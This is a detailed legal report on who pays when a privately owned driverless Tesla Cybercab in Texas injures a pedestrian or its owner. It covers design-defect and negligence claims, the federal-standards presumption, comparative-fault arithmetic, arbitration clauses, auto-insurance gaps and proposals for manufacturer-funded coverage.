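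The motorist who cut in would face an ordinary negligence claim. The claim doesn't require contact between the two cars, because a driver who forces another vehicle to swerve can foresee that it might hit someone. The motorist would respond that a competent driver would have braked instead of steering toward the curb. This would shift blame to Tesla, so the motorist and the pedestrian would probably want much of the same evidence about the software.

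### A design-defect claim against Tesla

Tesla often defends crash cases by blaming the driver. After a Model 3 hit a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Nobody in a Cybercab can override the system that way, but the pedestrian would still have to prove a case against Tesla.

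A product can be defective because one unit departs from its intended design, because its warnings are inadequate, or because the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A misaligned camera in a single car would be a manufacturing defect, while software that makes every Cybercab swerve in the same situation would be a design defect. Texas has let bystanders bring such claims since *Darryl v. Ford* (1969), so the pedestrian doesn't need to have bought or used the car.

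A Texas jury decides whether a design is unreasonably dangerous by weighing its usefulness against its risks. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 82. Products Liability* also requires the injured person to prove that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect was a "producing cause" of the injury. The alternative must have been likely to prevent the injury or significantly reduce its risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness, and it must have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control.

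In *Casey v. Toyota* (2014), a federal appeals court applying Texas law added that the alternative must not create an equal or greater risk in other circumstances. Tesla could therefore argue, as the Chamber of Commerce did in the *Benavides* appeal, that more sensitive braking can cause rear-end collisions. The pedestrian's expert would need to show that the alternative was safer overall.

Plausible alternative designs include adding radar or lidar, making the car brake instead of swerving when it can't see the curb, and preventing it from starting a trip with a dirty camera. The last would be cheap, and Tesla could not easily defend itself by saying it had warned the owner. In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a prominent warning on a tire, which then exploded. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld his damages award, because a manufacturer that can reasonably eliminate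 a danger by changing the design may not simply warn about it.

Software updates complicate the question of when the car left Tesla's control. Tesla might deliver a Cybercab in December and update its driving software in June. If the car crashed in July, it would make little sense to judge the new software by what was feasible in December. A court could treat each update as a design that left Tesla's control on the day Tesla sent it. The pedestrian might argue that a car Tesla can update and disable never fully leaves the company's control. The chapter dates from 1993 and addresses neither possibility.

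### Proving what the software did wrong

In *Nissan Motor v. Armstrong* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court threw out a verdict over a car that had allegedly accelerated by itself. It held that a malfunction alone doesn't ordinarily prove a defect, and that a plaintiff can use other incidents as evidence only if they are reasonably similar. The pedestrian therefore could not prove a defect with the swerve alone, or with many complaints about Tesla's robotaxis speeding near schools.

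An expert would have to explain whether the software failed to detect the pedestrian, mispredicted the other car's path, or got both right but selected a bad maneuver. With a neural network, the expert may not be able to identify a faulty line of code. But the expert could rerun the same software on the recorded camera images to see whether it swerves again, then try a different version. A version that brakes in time would be good evidence of both the defect and a safer alternative.

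Tesla has the software and most of the data. Under section 547.615 of the Transportation Code, other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order to read a car's recording device, so the owner could help the pedestrian by consenting or slow the case by refusing. Getting the driving software would be harder. In *In re Continental General Tire* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make a tire company reveal a rubber formula because the plaintiffs had not shown they needed the trade secret for a fair trial. A pedestrian who needs to rerun the software has a better argument than those plaintiffs did, and a judge could allow only the experts to see it.

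Tesla may well change the software after the crash. Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, the pedestrian generally could not use that change to prove a defect, but could use it to show that a safer design was feasible if Tesla denied that one was. The same rule lets a plaintiff use a manufacturer's written notice telling buyers of a defect to prove that defect, so a recall letter could be far more damaging to Tesla than a software update made without one.

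### Could manual controls be the safer alternative?

The pedestrian might argue that the Cybercab should have had a steering wheel and pedals. These controls are feasible, since Tesla fits them to the Model Ys in its robotaxi service. But the pedestrian would have to show that the controls would probably have prevented this crash. The owner was on the way to dinner, had no duty to watch the road, and would have had perhaps a second to react. If the car had been empty, the controls would have made no difference.

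Tesla could also say that manual controls would impair the car's usefulness, because people who can't drive may want one without them. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court said that adding two wheels and a cab to a motorcycle would make it safer, but it would no longer be a motorcycle. Tesla would say the same about adding a driver's seat to a driverless car. That comparison goes a little too far, since a Waymo robotaxi has a steering wheel and still drives itself, but the argument that the car should have had manual controls would probably still fail on causation.

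Manual controls would be a better alternative in a different crash. If a Cybercab stopped on a railroad crossing and a train hit it, a passenger with a steering wheel and pedals might have had time to drive clear. A simple control for moving the car slowly in an emergency might also have been enough, and would have interfered less with the design.

### Claims about how Tesla runs the service

After the sale, Tesla still chooses which streets the car may use, maintains the car and provides remote support. If Tesla had received several reports of Cybercabs swerving at this corner and still let them use the street, the pedestrian could claim that Tesla was negligent in running the service as well as in designing the car.

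In *Torrington v. Stutzman* (2000), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company can be liable if it undertakes a service that it should know is necessary for other people's protection, performs it carelessly and increases their risk. Texas manufacturers ordinarily have no duty to improve a product after selling it. But in *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979), a Texas appeals court found that a helicopter maker had taken on such a duty by trying to replace an older part. Tesla's regular software updates could support an argument that it has taken on a similar duty.

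The pedestrian would like to win on negligence alone, because that might avoid having to prove a safer alternative design. Tesla would resist by citing Chapter 82, which defines a products liability action as one over harm from an allegedly defective product, whatever the legal theory. A complaint that the software steered badly would probably fall under the chapter even if the pedestrian called it negligent driving, but one that Tesla ignored reports about a particular street has a better chance of falling outside it, because it looks more like a complaint about a service.

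### A parts supplier

Chapter 82 counts the maker of a component as a manufacturer, so the pedestrian could also sue a company that supplied a faulty camera. A supplier is not usually responsible for how the carmaker uses a sound part. In *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court held that a seat supplier did not have to cover a truck maker's losses when the case was not based on a defect in the seat. If the camera worked as specified but Tesla's software processed its images incorrectly, the supplier should owe nothing.

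If the camera had gone blank because of a bad connector, the supplier could be liable for a manufacturing defect. The pedestrian might still blame Tesla for letting the car keep driving without a working camera.

### Section 82.008 and the federal standards

Texas law gives manufacturers a defense that could end a design claim before a jury weighs the risks. Under section 82.008, a court presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that complied with mandatory federal safety standards. The standards must have applied to the product when the company made it and "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm". The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standards were inadequate to protect the public.

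The defense can defeat a large jury award, as it did in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, which the Supreme Court of Texas decided in June 2024. Milburn was riding in the third row of a Honda minivan. Her seat belt came down from the ceiling and had a detachable lower anchor, which nobody had fastened, so the belt crossed her shoulder but not her lap. The crash left her quadriplegic, and a jury put the damages at about $37 million. The court threw out the whole award against Honda because the federal standard expressly allowed that kind of belt, NHTSA had considered the risk of misuse, and Milburn's experts had not examined the agency's reasoning.

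An earlier case, *Kia v. Ruiz* (2014), is closer to the Cybercab crash. An airbag failed to inflate, allegedly because of bad wiring connectors. Kia's car had passed the federal crash test, but that test did not address the risk that the airbag wouldn't inflate. The court refused to apply the presumption. The federal brake standard similarly measures how quickly a Cybercab stops once something applies the brakes, not whether the software detects a person at the curb. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking that includes tests with pedestrians, but it gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

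Tesla therefore probably can't use the presumption against a claim about how the car drove. It might still try if the pedestrian argued that the car should have had manual controls.

No Texas court appears to have decided the question, but on this report's analysis, Tesla could not claim the benefit of a federal requirement while also arguing that the same requirement doesn't apply to the Cybercab. To earn the presumption, Tesla must establish that it complied with standards that were "applicable to the product at the time of manufacture". Tesla therefore can't count the foot-brake rule as one it obeyed if the rule doesn't apply, and if the rule does apply, Tesla probably broke it.

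But a standard contains many separate requirements. Tesla could consistently argue that the car meets the stopping-distance rules, which apply, and that the foot-control rule does not apply. Texas also allows a defendant to plead inconsistent defenses in the alternative, so Tesla could raise both arguments even if they conflicted. It would still have to prove that the car complied with a requirement that governed the risk.

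Tesla has a reasonable argument that the presumption covers the lack of a steering wheel. No federal standard requires one, and the court said in *Kia* that the presumption would protect a carmaker sued for leaving out a third airbag when the standard required only two. However, the Supreme Court of Texas expressly left open in *Milburn* whether the presumption covers a design that a standard neither authorizes nor forbids. Tesla's position is much weaker on the brake pedal because the standard requires a foot control.

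The court also held in *Milburn* that judges, not juries, will usually decide whether the presumption applies. Before NHTSA finishes its audit, a Texas judge might therefore have to rule on whether the Cybercab meets the brake standard. It would not bind NHTSA, but it would be the first court ruling on the question, and other owners and injured people would cite it.

If Tesla did get the presumption, the pedestrian would have good grounds to rebut it. The court in *Milburn* suggested that a plaintiff could succeed by showing that NHTSA had failed to consider a risk, or that new technology had made a standard inadequate. NHTSA wrote most of the relevant standards for cars with human drivers and started work on driving standards for automated systems only in 2026. The pedestrian would still need a witness who knows how NHTSA makes its rules, since Milburn lost partly for lack of one.

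The presumption also fails if the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's view of whether its standards were adequate. Tesla's confidential answer to NHTSA concerns whether the car complies, not whether the standards are adequate. Even a misleading answer might not defeat the presumption unless NHTSA also used it to assess its standards.

A second presumption in section 82.008 protects products that the federal government licensed or approved before sale. Tesla can't use this presumption because it certified the Cybercab itself. Zoox could try to use it, since NHTSA examined the company's robotaxi before granting an exemption.

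### Federal law and the pedestrian's claim

Section 30103(e) of the Safety Act preserves injury claims against companies that met the federal standards, but as the Supreme Court of Texas pointed out, Texas has chosen to give those companies more protection. It did so by limiting its own injury law in Section 82.008. A state without such a statute could let the jury decide whether the company is liable.

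Section 30103(e) does not protect every claim from federal preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the US Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because a state rule requiring airbags would have defeated NHTSA's plan to phase in a mix of airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices.

The same court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A woman died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. The federal standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt, but NHTSA allowed the choice mainly because of cost. Giving manufacturers that choice was not a significant goal of the rule, so the family could sue. A state claim therefore does not conflict with federal law merely because a federal standard gives manufacturers options.

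The pedestrian's claim about the swerve should survive under both decisions. NHTSA has set no standard for how a driverless car should react when another car cuts in, and no federal plan depends on leaving that choice to Tesla. The agency's delay in writing a standard doesn't block the claim either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had studied such guards and decided not to require them.

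A claim that the Cybercab needed a brake pedal can hardly conflict with a federal rule that still requires one. If NHTSA drops the requirement for driverless cars, Tesla could cite *Geier* and argue that, for cars built under the new rule, the claim conflicts with NHTSA's deliberate choice to allow cars without pedals. The pedestrian would cite *Williamson*, and the outcome would depend on the reasons NHTSA gave for the change.

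### Dividing the $1 million

In a Texas injury case, the jury divides responsibility by percentage among everyone responsible, including the injured person and anyone who has already settled. Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 33. Proportionate Responsibility*, an injured person who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing. Otherwise, the court reduces the award by the injured person's percentage.

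Under *Section 33.013. Amount of Liability* (Justia, 2023), a defendant normally owes only its own percentage of the damages. The main exception is a defendant more than 50% responsible, which is liable for everything the injured person can recover. In *Milburn*, the jury assigned 63% of the blame to Honda, 32% to the minivan's driver and 5% to Milburn. Honda was therefore also liable for the driver's share, less what other defendants had paid in settlements, until the appeal succeeded.

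Suppose the jury in the Cybercab example assigns 70% of the responsibility to Tesla for the software, 20% to the motorist for cutting in and 10% to the owner for dismissing the message. The table compares this split with three other outcomes.

| Jury's division of blame | Most Tesla must pay | Most the motorist must pay | Most the owner must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla 70%, motorist 20%, owner 10% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
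| Tesla 50%, motorist 40%, owner 10% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Tesla 60%, motorist 10%, owner 10%, pedestrian 20% | $800,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tesla 35%, owner 10%, pedestrian 55% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

These amounts are limits, and the pedestrian can't collect the same loss twice. With Tesla at 70%, the pedestrian would probably collect the full $1 million from the company. Tesla could then recover up to $200,000 from the motorist and $100,000 from the owner, under the rule in Public.Law's *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 33.015*. If the motorist had no money, Tesla would bear the motorist's $200,000 share.

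At exactly 50%, Tesla would owe only half the damages, and the pedestrian would bear the risk that the motorist couldn't pay. One percentage point could therefore be worth several hundred thousand dollars to the pedestrian. Tesla's lawyers would have good reason to emphasize the owner's dirty camera even if they expected the owner to get only a small share of the blame for it.

The owner is worth suing for the same reason. If the pedestrian sued only Tesla, Tesla could still name the owner as a responsible third party and ask the jury to assign the owner a percentage of responsibility. Because the owner would not be a defendant, the pedestrian could collect that share only if Tesla was more than 50% responsible and therefore had to pay it.

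The result changes if the motorist settles for $50,000 before trial and the jury then assigns 70 percent of the blame to Tesla, 20 percent to the motorist and 10 percent to the owner. The court subtracts the $50,000, leaving Tesla liable for $950,000. Tesla can't seek contribution from someone who has settled, so it could recover only the owner's $100,000 and would end up paying $850,000. A defendant that expects to be found mostly responsible therefore has reason to worry about another party settling for a small amount.

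Who actually pays the pedestrian first depends on insurance, but insurance does not change the jury's percentages.

The $1 million doesn't include punitive damages, which Texas calls exemplary damages. To win them, the pedestrian would need clear and convincing evidence of fraud, malice or gross negligence, and the jury would have to be unanimous. Texas generally caps these damages at twice the economic losses, plus up to $750,000 of noneconomic losses. In this example the cap would be $1.6 million. In *Benavides*, Texas's cap would have been lower than Florida's if most of the victims' losses were noneconomic.

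### If the owner is the injured passenger

Suppose the Cybercab swerves into a concrete wall instead, and the owner suffers the $1 million in losses. The owner can bring the same claims against Tesla and the motorist. If the jury again divides the blame 70, 20 and 10, the owner's 10% reduces the recovery to $900,000. Because Tesla's share is over 50%, it could have to pay the full $900,000 and then seek $200,000 from the motorist.

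Tesla could not reduce the award merely because the owner failed to notice a flaw in the software. In *General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that consumers have no duty to discover or guard against a product defect, but that other careless conduct still counts toward their share of responsibility. Sanchez had left his truck without properly securing it, and the court upheld the jury's finding that he was 50% responsible for his own death. Dismissing a camera message is closer to what Sanchez did than to failing to find a hidden defect.

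Unlike the pedestrian, the owner has signed a contract with Tesla. *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (Chemello, 2026) says all new Tesla sales contracts contain an arbitration clause. MATR's *Bought a Tesla?* (2026) says the clause covers even serious injury and death by default. If the Cybercab agreement has this clause and the owner did not opt out in time, the owner's claim against Tesla would go to an arbitrator.

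Texas's arbitration statute excludes personal injury claims unless both sides agreed in writing to arbitrate, on the advice of their lawyers. An owner who ordered a car online almost certainly did not have a lawyer sign the order. But federal arbitration law has no such exception, and it overrides the Texas statute when the contract involves interstate commerce, as a car sale by Tesla probably does.

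In arbitration, the owner would still be protected by Texas's injury rules, because the arbitrator is supposed to apply the same law on defects and shared fault. But the owner would lose the jury and nearly all chance of an appeal. Under Tesla's standard agreement, the arbitration would take place in the buyer's home city or county, after a 60-day period for resolving the dispute. That is convenient for a dispute over a repair bill, but less attractive for someone with a $1 million injury who wants a jury to hear the case against Tesla's software.

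Arbitration would also split the case, because the motorist never agreed to it. Suppose an arbitrator assigns 40% of the responsibility to Tesla, 50% to the motorist and 10% to the owner, while a jury in the separate court case assigns 70% to Tesla, 20% to the motorist and 10% to the owner. The owner would collect $400,000 from Tesla and $200,000 from the motorist, for a total of $600,000, although their combined share is $900,000 under either decision.

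If the owner died, the family would probably have to arbitrate as well. In *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009), the Texas Supreme Court held that relatives bringing a wrongful-death claim are bound by the dead person's arbitration agreement. The friend in the other seat could ordinarily go to court. It is less certain that a spouse could. In *Taylor Morrison v. Ha* (2023), the same court made a buyer's wife and children arbitrate claims about defects in the family's house, although they had not signed the purchase contract. Tesla could argue that a family car is similar, but the wife and children lived in the house, and an occasional passenger benefits much less from the contract.

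Tesla might also invoke the limits on damages in its standard agreement. Those limits concern claims arising from the agreement itself, so they fit a dispute over the purchase better than an injury claim based on a defective design. Under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a limit on consequential damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable. In *Dresser Industries v. Page Petroleum* (1993), the Texas Supreme Court held that a clause releasing a company from its own negligence must be conspicuous and must state that purpose expressly. Tesla's standard clause does not mention negligence. A court or arbitrator might apply another state's contract law, but few states would let the clause defeat a claim for serious injury.

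The subscription could contain a separate cap. For subscribers to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla limits reimbursement in a dispute to one monthly payment. A similar clause for the Cybercab would limit an owner with $1 million in losses to $299. Tesla's *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service* cap a passenger's claim at the price of the ride or $100, whichever is greater. Tesla would probably struggle to enforce either limit against a serious injury claim, although it could argue that driving software is a service and that the Code's rules on goods don't apply. The owner would reply that the software came with a car that can't move without it.

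## Insurance for a car its owner cannot drive

Texas requires a privately owned Cybercab to have liability insurance, and Tesla leaves the owner to buy it. But a standard policy pays only what the owner legally owes, which is usually nothing if the owner did nothing wrong. The pedestrian in the example could therefore get nothing from the Cybercab's insurer, even though the software caused the injury.

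### The minimum Texas requires

Texas's driverless vehicle law requires whatever insurance coverage other laws require for the vehicle's "type and use", rather than setting its own amount. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026) gives the required coverage for a private car as $30,000 for each injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in one crash, and $25,000 for property damage. The law also accepts self-insurance, but Texas allows this only for people with more than 25 registered vehicles.

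Counsel Stack's *Minimum Coverage Amounts; Exclusions* (2026) shows that the current minimums for injuries have applied since January 2011. They would cover 3% of the pedestrian's $1 million loss. The minimum for property damage would not cover the cost of replacing a $29,990 Cybercab that another driver wrecked.

Smith counts 19 states that, like Texas, apply their ordinary insurance minimums to driverless cars. Alabama requires $100,000 of coverage for a privately owned driverless car, and Kentucky requires $1 million. Muller does not report how much coverage Tesla's agreement requires, but an owner with a house or savings to protect would be unwise to buy only the Texas minimum.

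### What a standard policy covers

Texas's *Motor Vehicle Safety Responsibility Act* defines financial responsibility as the ability to pay damages "for liability for a collision". Texas insurers may write their own policies, subject to state review, but many still follow an older standard form. Under that form, the insurer pays damages for which a covered person becomes "legally responsible" because of an auto accident. The policy covers the owner, the owner's family and other people using the car.

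The insurer also has a duty to provide a lawyer. In *GuideOne v. Fielder Road Baptist Church* (2006), the Texas Supreme Court held that this duty generally depends on what the complaint alleges, not on the facts established later. If the pedestrian falsely accused the owner of ignoring a dirty camera, the insurer would still have to defend the owner. This legal defense may be the most useful part of the liability coverage for a careful owner.

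The older policy form does not exclude cars that drive themselves, and it should cover an owner's own carelessness unless the insurer has added an exclusion. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) is therefore too broad for a private owner in Texas when it says standard policies don't usually cover the risks of self-driving cars.

The pedestrian might argue that the owner's policy also covers Tesla, because Tesla uses the car, through its software, with the owner's permission. Section 601.076 of the Transportation Code requires coverage for another "person" who uses the car with permission, and Texas statutes generally count companies as persons. However, Tesla does not use the car in the ordinary sense, and the older form excludes people in the business of selling or servicing vehicles. No court appears to have considered the argument, and even if it succeeded,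 it could add no more than the policy's limit.

### The gap for an injured stranger

Suppose the owner had not ignored any messages, and a jury would assign 80% of the responsibility to Tesla and 20% to the motorist. The owner's insurer would owe the pedestrian nothing. If the motorist had only minimum coverage, the motorist's insurer would pay $30,000, and the pedestrian would depend on Tesla for the other $970,000.

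Tesla can afford to pay, so the pedestrian's problems are delay and having to prove a defect. If a human driver had carelessly swerved the same way, the pedestrian would have had to prove only ordinary negligence, and the driver's insurance would have applied. Texas doesn't let the pedestrian sue the owner's insurer directly until a judgment or settlement establishes that the owner owes money.

The pedestrian's own auto policy might help a little. Personal injury protection pays medical bills and some lost income regardless of fault, and it covers policyholders hit by a car while walking. Texas insurers must offer it, but they do not have to offer more than $2,500, and customers can reject it in writing.

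Uninsured and underinsured motorist coverage is of limited use here. It protects people who are "legally entitled to recover" from the "owners or operators" of vehicles with too little insurance. The Cybercab's owner owes nothing, and its legal operator is software, which cannot owe anyone money. The pedestrian could still use this coverage for any part of the motorist's $200,000 share that the motorist's own policy doesn't pay, but probably not for harm from a defect that was Tesla's fault.

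### From the first notice to payment

An owner who is hurt or whose car is damaged is in a better position than the pedestrian because several kinds of coverage pay without proof of a defect. The table lists the coverage an owner could buy.

| Coverage | What it pays | Difficulty with a Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | What the owner owes others, plus a lawyer | Usually nothing for a stranger if the owner is blameless |
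| Collision | Damage to the car, less a deductible, regardless of fault | Recovering the cost from Tesla may not be worthwhile |
| Medical payments or personal injury protection | Medical bills of people in the car, regardless of fault | The policy may describe the people it covers by reference to a driver |
| Uninsured motorist | What an uninsured motorist owes the owner or passengers | Strict rules apply if nobody can identify the motorist |

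Wording about drivers is a risk for Cybercab owners. Tesla says the medical payments coverage it sells in some states covers "the insured driver" and passengers. A court would probably treat a Cybercab owner as a passenger, but a buyer would be safer asking the insurer to confirm that in writing.

The owner has to report the crash promptly and cooperate with the insurer. On an owner's own claim, the insurer has 15 days to acknowledge it and start investigating. It must accept or reject the claim within 15 business days of receiving the documents it needs, though it can take up to 45 more days if it explains why. If it accepts the claim, it has five business days to pay. An insurer that pays late can owe 18% annual interest. These deadlines do not apply to the pedestrian's claim against the owner.

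Uninsured-motorist claims can take longer. In *Brainard v. Trinity Universal* (2006), the Texas Supreme Court held that an insurer does not have to pay this benefit until a court has established the other motorist's liability and the amount of the damages. If the motorist is unknown, Texas law also requires physical contact between the vehicles. In the example, the motorist cut in without touching the Cybercab, so if that motorist then drove away, an injured owner would get nothing from this coverage unless someone could identify the other car, perhaps from a license plate recorded by the Cybercab's cameras.

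Driving data matters most when a claim depends on fault. The Zebra's *Insuring the In-Between* predicts that adjusters will need sensor data and records of when the automated system was engaged, and that claims will take longer as a result. For a Cybercab, the useful records explain why the software steered the car as it did, and Tesla holds most of them.

A live connection to the car may not solve this. For an earlier product, the insurance agency Roamly reads trip times, miles driven, the software version and incident flags, but not cabin video. An adjuster could learn from this data when the crash happened and which software was running, but probably not whether the software had detected the pedestrian.

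If the owner dismissed the camera message and is 10% responsible, the owner owes $100,000. A minimum policy pays $30,000, leaving the owner to pay the other $70,000. The pedestrian might offer to release the owner in return for the $30,000. The insurer would have good reason to accept, because under a Texas rule from *Stowers* (1929), an insurer that unreasonably refuses such an offer can become liable for the whole judgment against its customer.

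### Recovering the money from Tesla

Through subrogation, an insurer that has paid a claim can often take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. The Zebra expects subrogation to become more common with self-driving cars, but it may be less effective in Texas than that expectation implies.

When the owner's insurer pays a stranger, the main obstacle to recovering money from Tesla is *Beech Aircraft v. Jinkins* (1987). The Texas Supreme Court held that a defendant who settles an injured person's entire claim cannot then recover a share from another wrongdoer. If the insurer paid the pedestrian the full $1 million, it could not recover Tesla's 70%. If it paid only the owner's 10%, it would have nothing to recover. Either way, the insurer has no reason to pay first and seek reimbursement from Tesla later.

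Collision claims are easier to transfer but probably too small to pursue. If the insurer pays $25,000 for a wrecked Cybercab and takes over the owner's claim, an expert analysis of the software could easily cost more than the car. Under *Mid Continent Aircraft v. Curry County Spraying* (1978), a buyer must generally rely on contract or warranty law when a defective product damages only itself. The insurer also takes the claim subject to any arbitration clause and limits on damages the owner accepted.

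An insurer with many similar crashes could spread that expense over all of them. With only a few private Cybercabs on the road, an insurer would more likely absorb the losses and raise premiums, so owners would pay for some of Tesla's software errors.

Fleet operators can arrange coverage differently. In slides on driverless fleets, the insurance broker Insurance Office of America (2023) said the operator's auto policy would apply first if the operator approved a maneuver, and product liability coverage would follow only if the software failed. It expected the companies to settle any overlap by contract. A private buyer never approves a maneuver and has little chance of changing Tesla's contract.

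### What insurers offer in late 2026

Roamly announced a policy for privately owned Cybercabs in Austin on 18 November, five days after Tesla's offer. According to Scott's *Roamly Targets Tesla* (2026), the policy connects to the car's data without extra hardware, and existing customers can add a Cybercab to their policy from the first day of ownership. Roamly says it will sell the coverage wherever Tesla sells the car.

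Scott's article, which closely follows the company's announcement, gives no price, limits or exclusions. It calls the lack of insurance for such cars a "significant coverage gap", but doesn't say whether the policy pays a third party when the owner is not at fault. A buyer should ask about this before relying on the policy. Roamly is an agent that sells policies underwritten by other companies, and it is unclear which insurer underwrites the Cybercab policy.

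The closest public price is for Roamly's insurance on rented Teslas, which costs $0.31 a mile while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is on and is underwritten by syndicates at Lloyd's of London. At that rate, 10,000 miles would cost $3,100, nearly as much as a year of the Autonomy Subscription. A Cybercab policy is a different product and could cost much more or less.

Roamly supports its rate by citing 5.3 million miles between serious injuries on Full Self-Driving, compared with 660,000 for the average human driver. Even if the comparison is fair, a person was supposed to be watching the road in those Teslas, so the figure is weak evidence about a car in which nobody can take over.

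Other insurers' discounts have the same limitation. Actuarial Review's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* reports that Lemonade now rewards customers for miles on Full Self-Driving. Tesla bases its own insurance premiums on mileage, use of supervised self-driving, and a Safety Score that measures how safely the customer drives, but a Cybercab owner does no driving that could be scored.

Tesla does not appear to have announced an insurance policy for private Cybercabs. It would be well placed to sell one because it has the crash data. But its insurance business would have little reason to prove that Tesla's software was defective, so it probably would not gather evidence for an injured owner's lawsuit.

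No insurer appears to have publicly refused to cover the car either, but insurers could still turn down a buyer who asks for a quote. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Happens to Auto Insurance When There Are No Drivers?* argues that commercial auto insurers have not seriously prepared for cars like this. When at least two insurers have rejected someone, a Texas plan assigns that person to a company that must sell them basic coverage. It is unclear how the plan would apply to a car with no driver or a buyer with no license.

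### When the same car carries paying passengers

If Tesla lets owners put their cars on its ride-hailing network, the required coverage will rise sharply during paid rides. The Texas Legislature's *Insurance for Transportation Network Company Drivers* sets the minimum coverage for those rides, and SB 2807 extended these requirements to driverless cars.

| Use of the car | Each injured person | All injured people | Property damage |
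|---|---|---|---|
| Private trip | $30,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Available for paid rides | $50,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Paid ride in progress | $1 million in total | Included | Included |

The owner, the ride-hailing company or both can buy this coverage. If the owner's policy has lapsed or is too small, the company must cover the claim from the first dollar. Coverage under the company's policy cannot depend on the owner's personal insurer first denying the claim.

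The statute treats the car itself as the "driver" whom the policy must cover. A car cannot owe damages, so a court would probably read this as requiring coverage for the company or owner responsible for it. If the policy insures Tesla, an injured pedestrian would have a much better chance of being paid from it than from a private policy that covers only a blameless owner. The pedestrian would still have to show that someone the policy covers was liable.

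The extension to driverless cars applies only to the part of the chapter that sets coverage requirements. Another part lets personal insurers exclude ride-hailing and requires the company to disclose when a driver logged on and off around the time of a crash, but it still uses a definition of a driver as "an individual". Personal insurers can probably rely on their older exclusions for carrying passengers for a fee, which the chapter preserves. Their right to Tesla's records is less certain, though they would need those records to tell a private trip from a paid one.

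### Who should pay first?

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 instead requires the insurer to compensate people injured when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove that the owner was careless or the software defective. The insurer can then recover from anyone who was liable, including the manufacturer. If an owner fails to install a critical software update, the insurer can limit what it pays that owner, but it must still pay an injured stranger.

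In the example, the British rule would require the Cybercab's insurer to pay the pedestrian's $1 million, and the insurer could then seek reimbursement from Tesla and the motorist. To get the same result, Texas would have to order insurers to pay first, raise the $30,000 minimum, and let an insurer that settles a claim recover from others, which *Jinkins* prevents. British insurers must provide unlimited coverage for injuries to others, and a Texas rule close to that would raise premiums.

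Another proposal is to make the manufacturer buy the insurance. Robotaxi companies already insure their own fleets. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes a program for Waymo's planned service in Germany that includes both fleet and product liability coverage. In 2019, two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposed that manufacturers eventually pay for all injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, without proof of a defect.

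Manufacturer-paid coverage suits the Cybercab better than most cars because Tesla controls the software, the service area and most of the data. Tesla would pay for its own errors and would be able to reduce them. It would presumably pass the cost on through the price or the subscription, but owners already have to buy insurance. Tesla should still be able to recover money from a motorist who cut in front of the car or an owner who ignored a warning. Otherwise, careless people would not pay their share of the damages.

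Defenders of the present system can fairly object that under either change, a pedestrian hit by a Cybercab would be paid, while one hit by an equally careful human driver may get nothing. Existing law also doesn't make a manufacturer pay for a crash that no reasonable design could have avoided. Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) considered it more likely that existing commercial insurance would be adapted in the near and middle term than that a new compensation scheme would be created.

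The best arrangement for a private Cybercab would probably combine the two proposals. Tesla would pay an insurer, which would compensate the stranger first and then recover money from anyone else at fault. Tesla could offer much of this voluntarily by including liability coverage in the $299 subscription.
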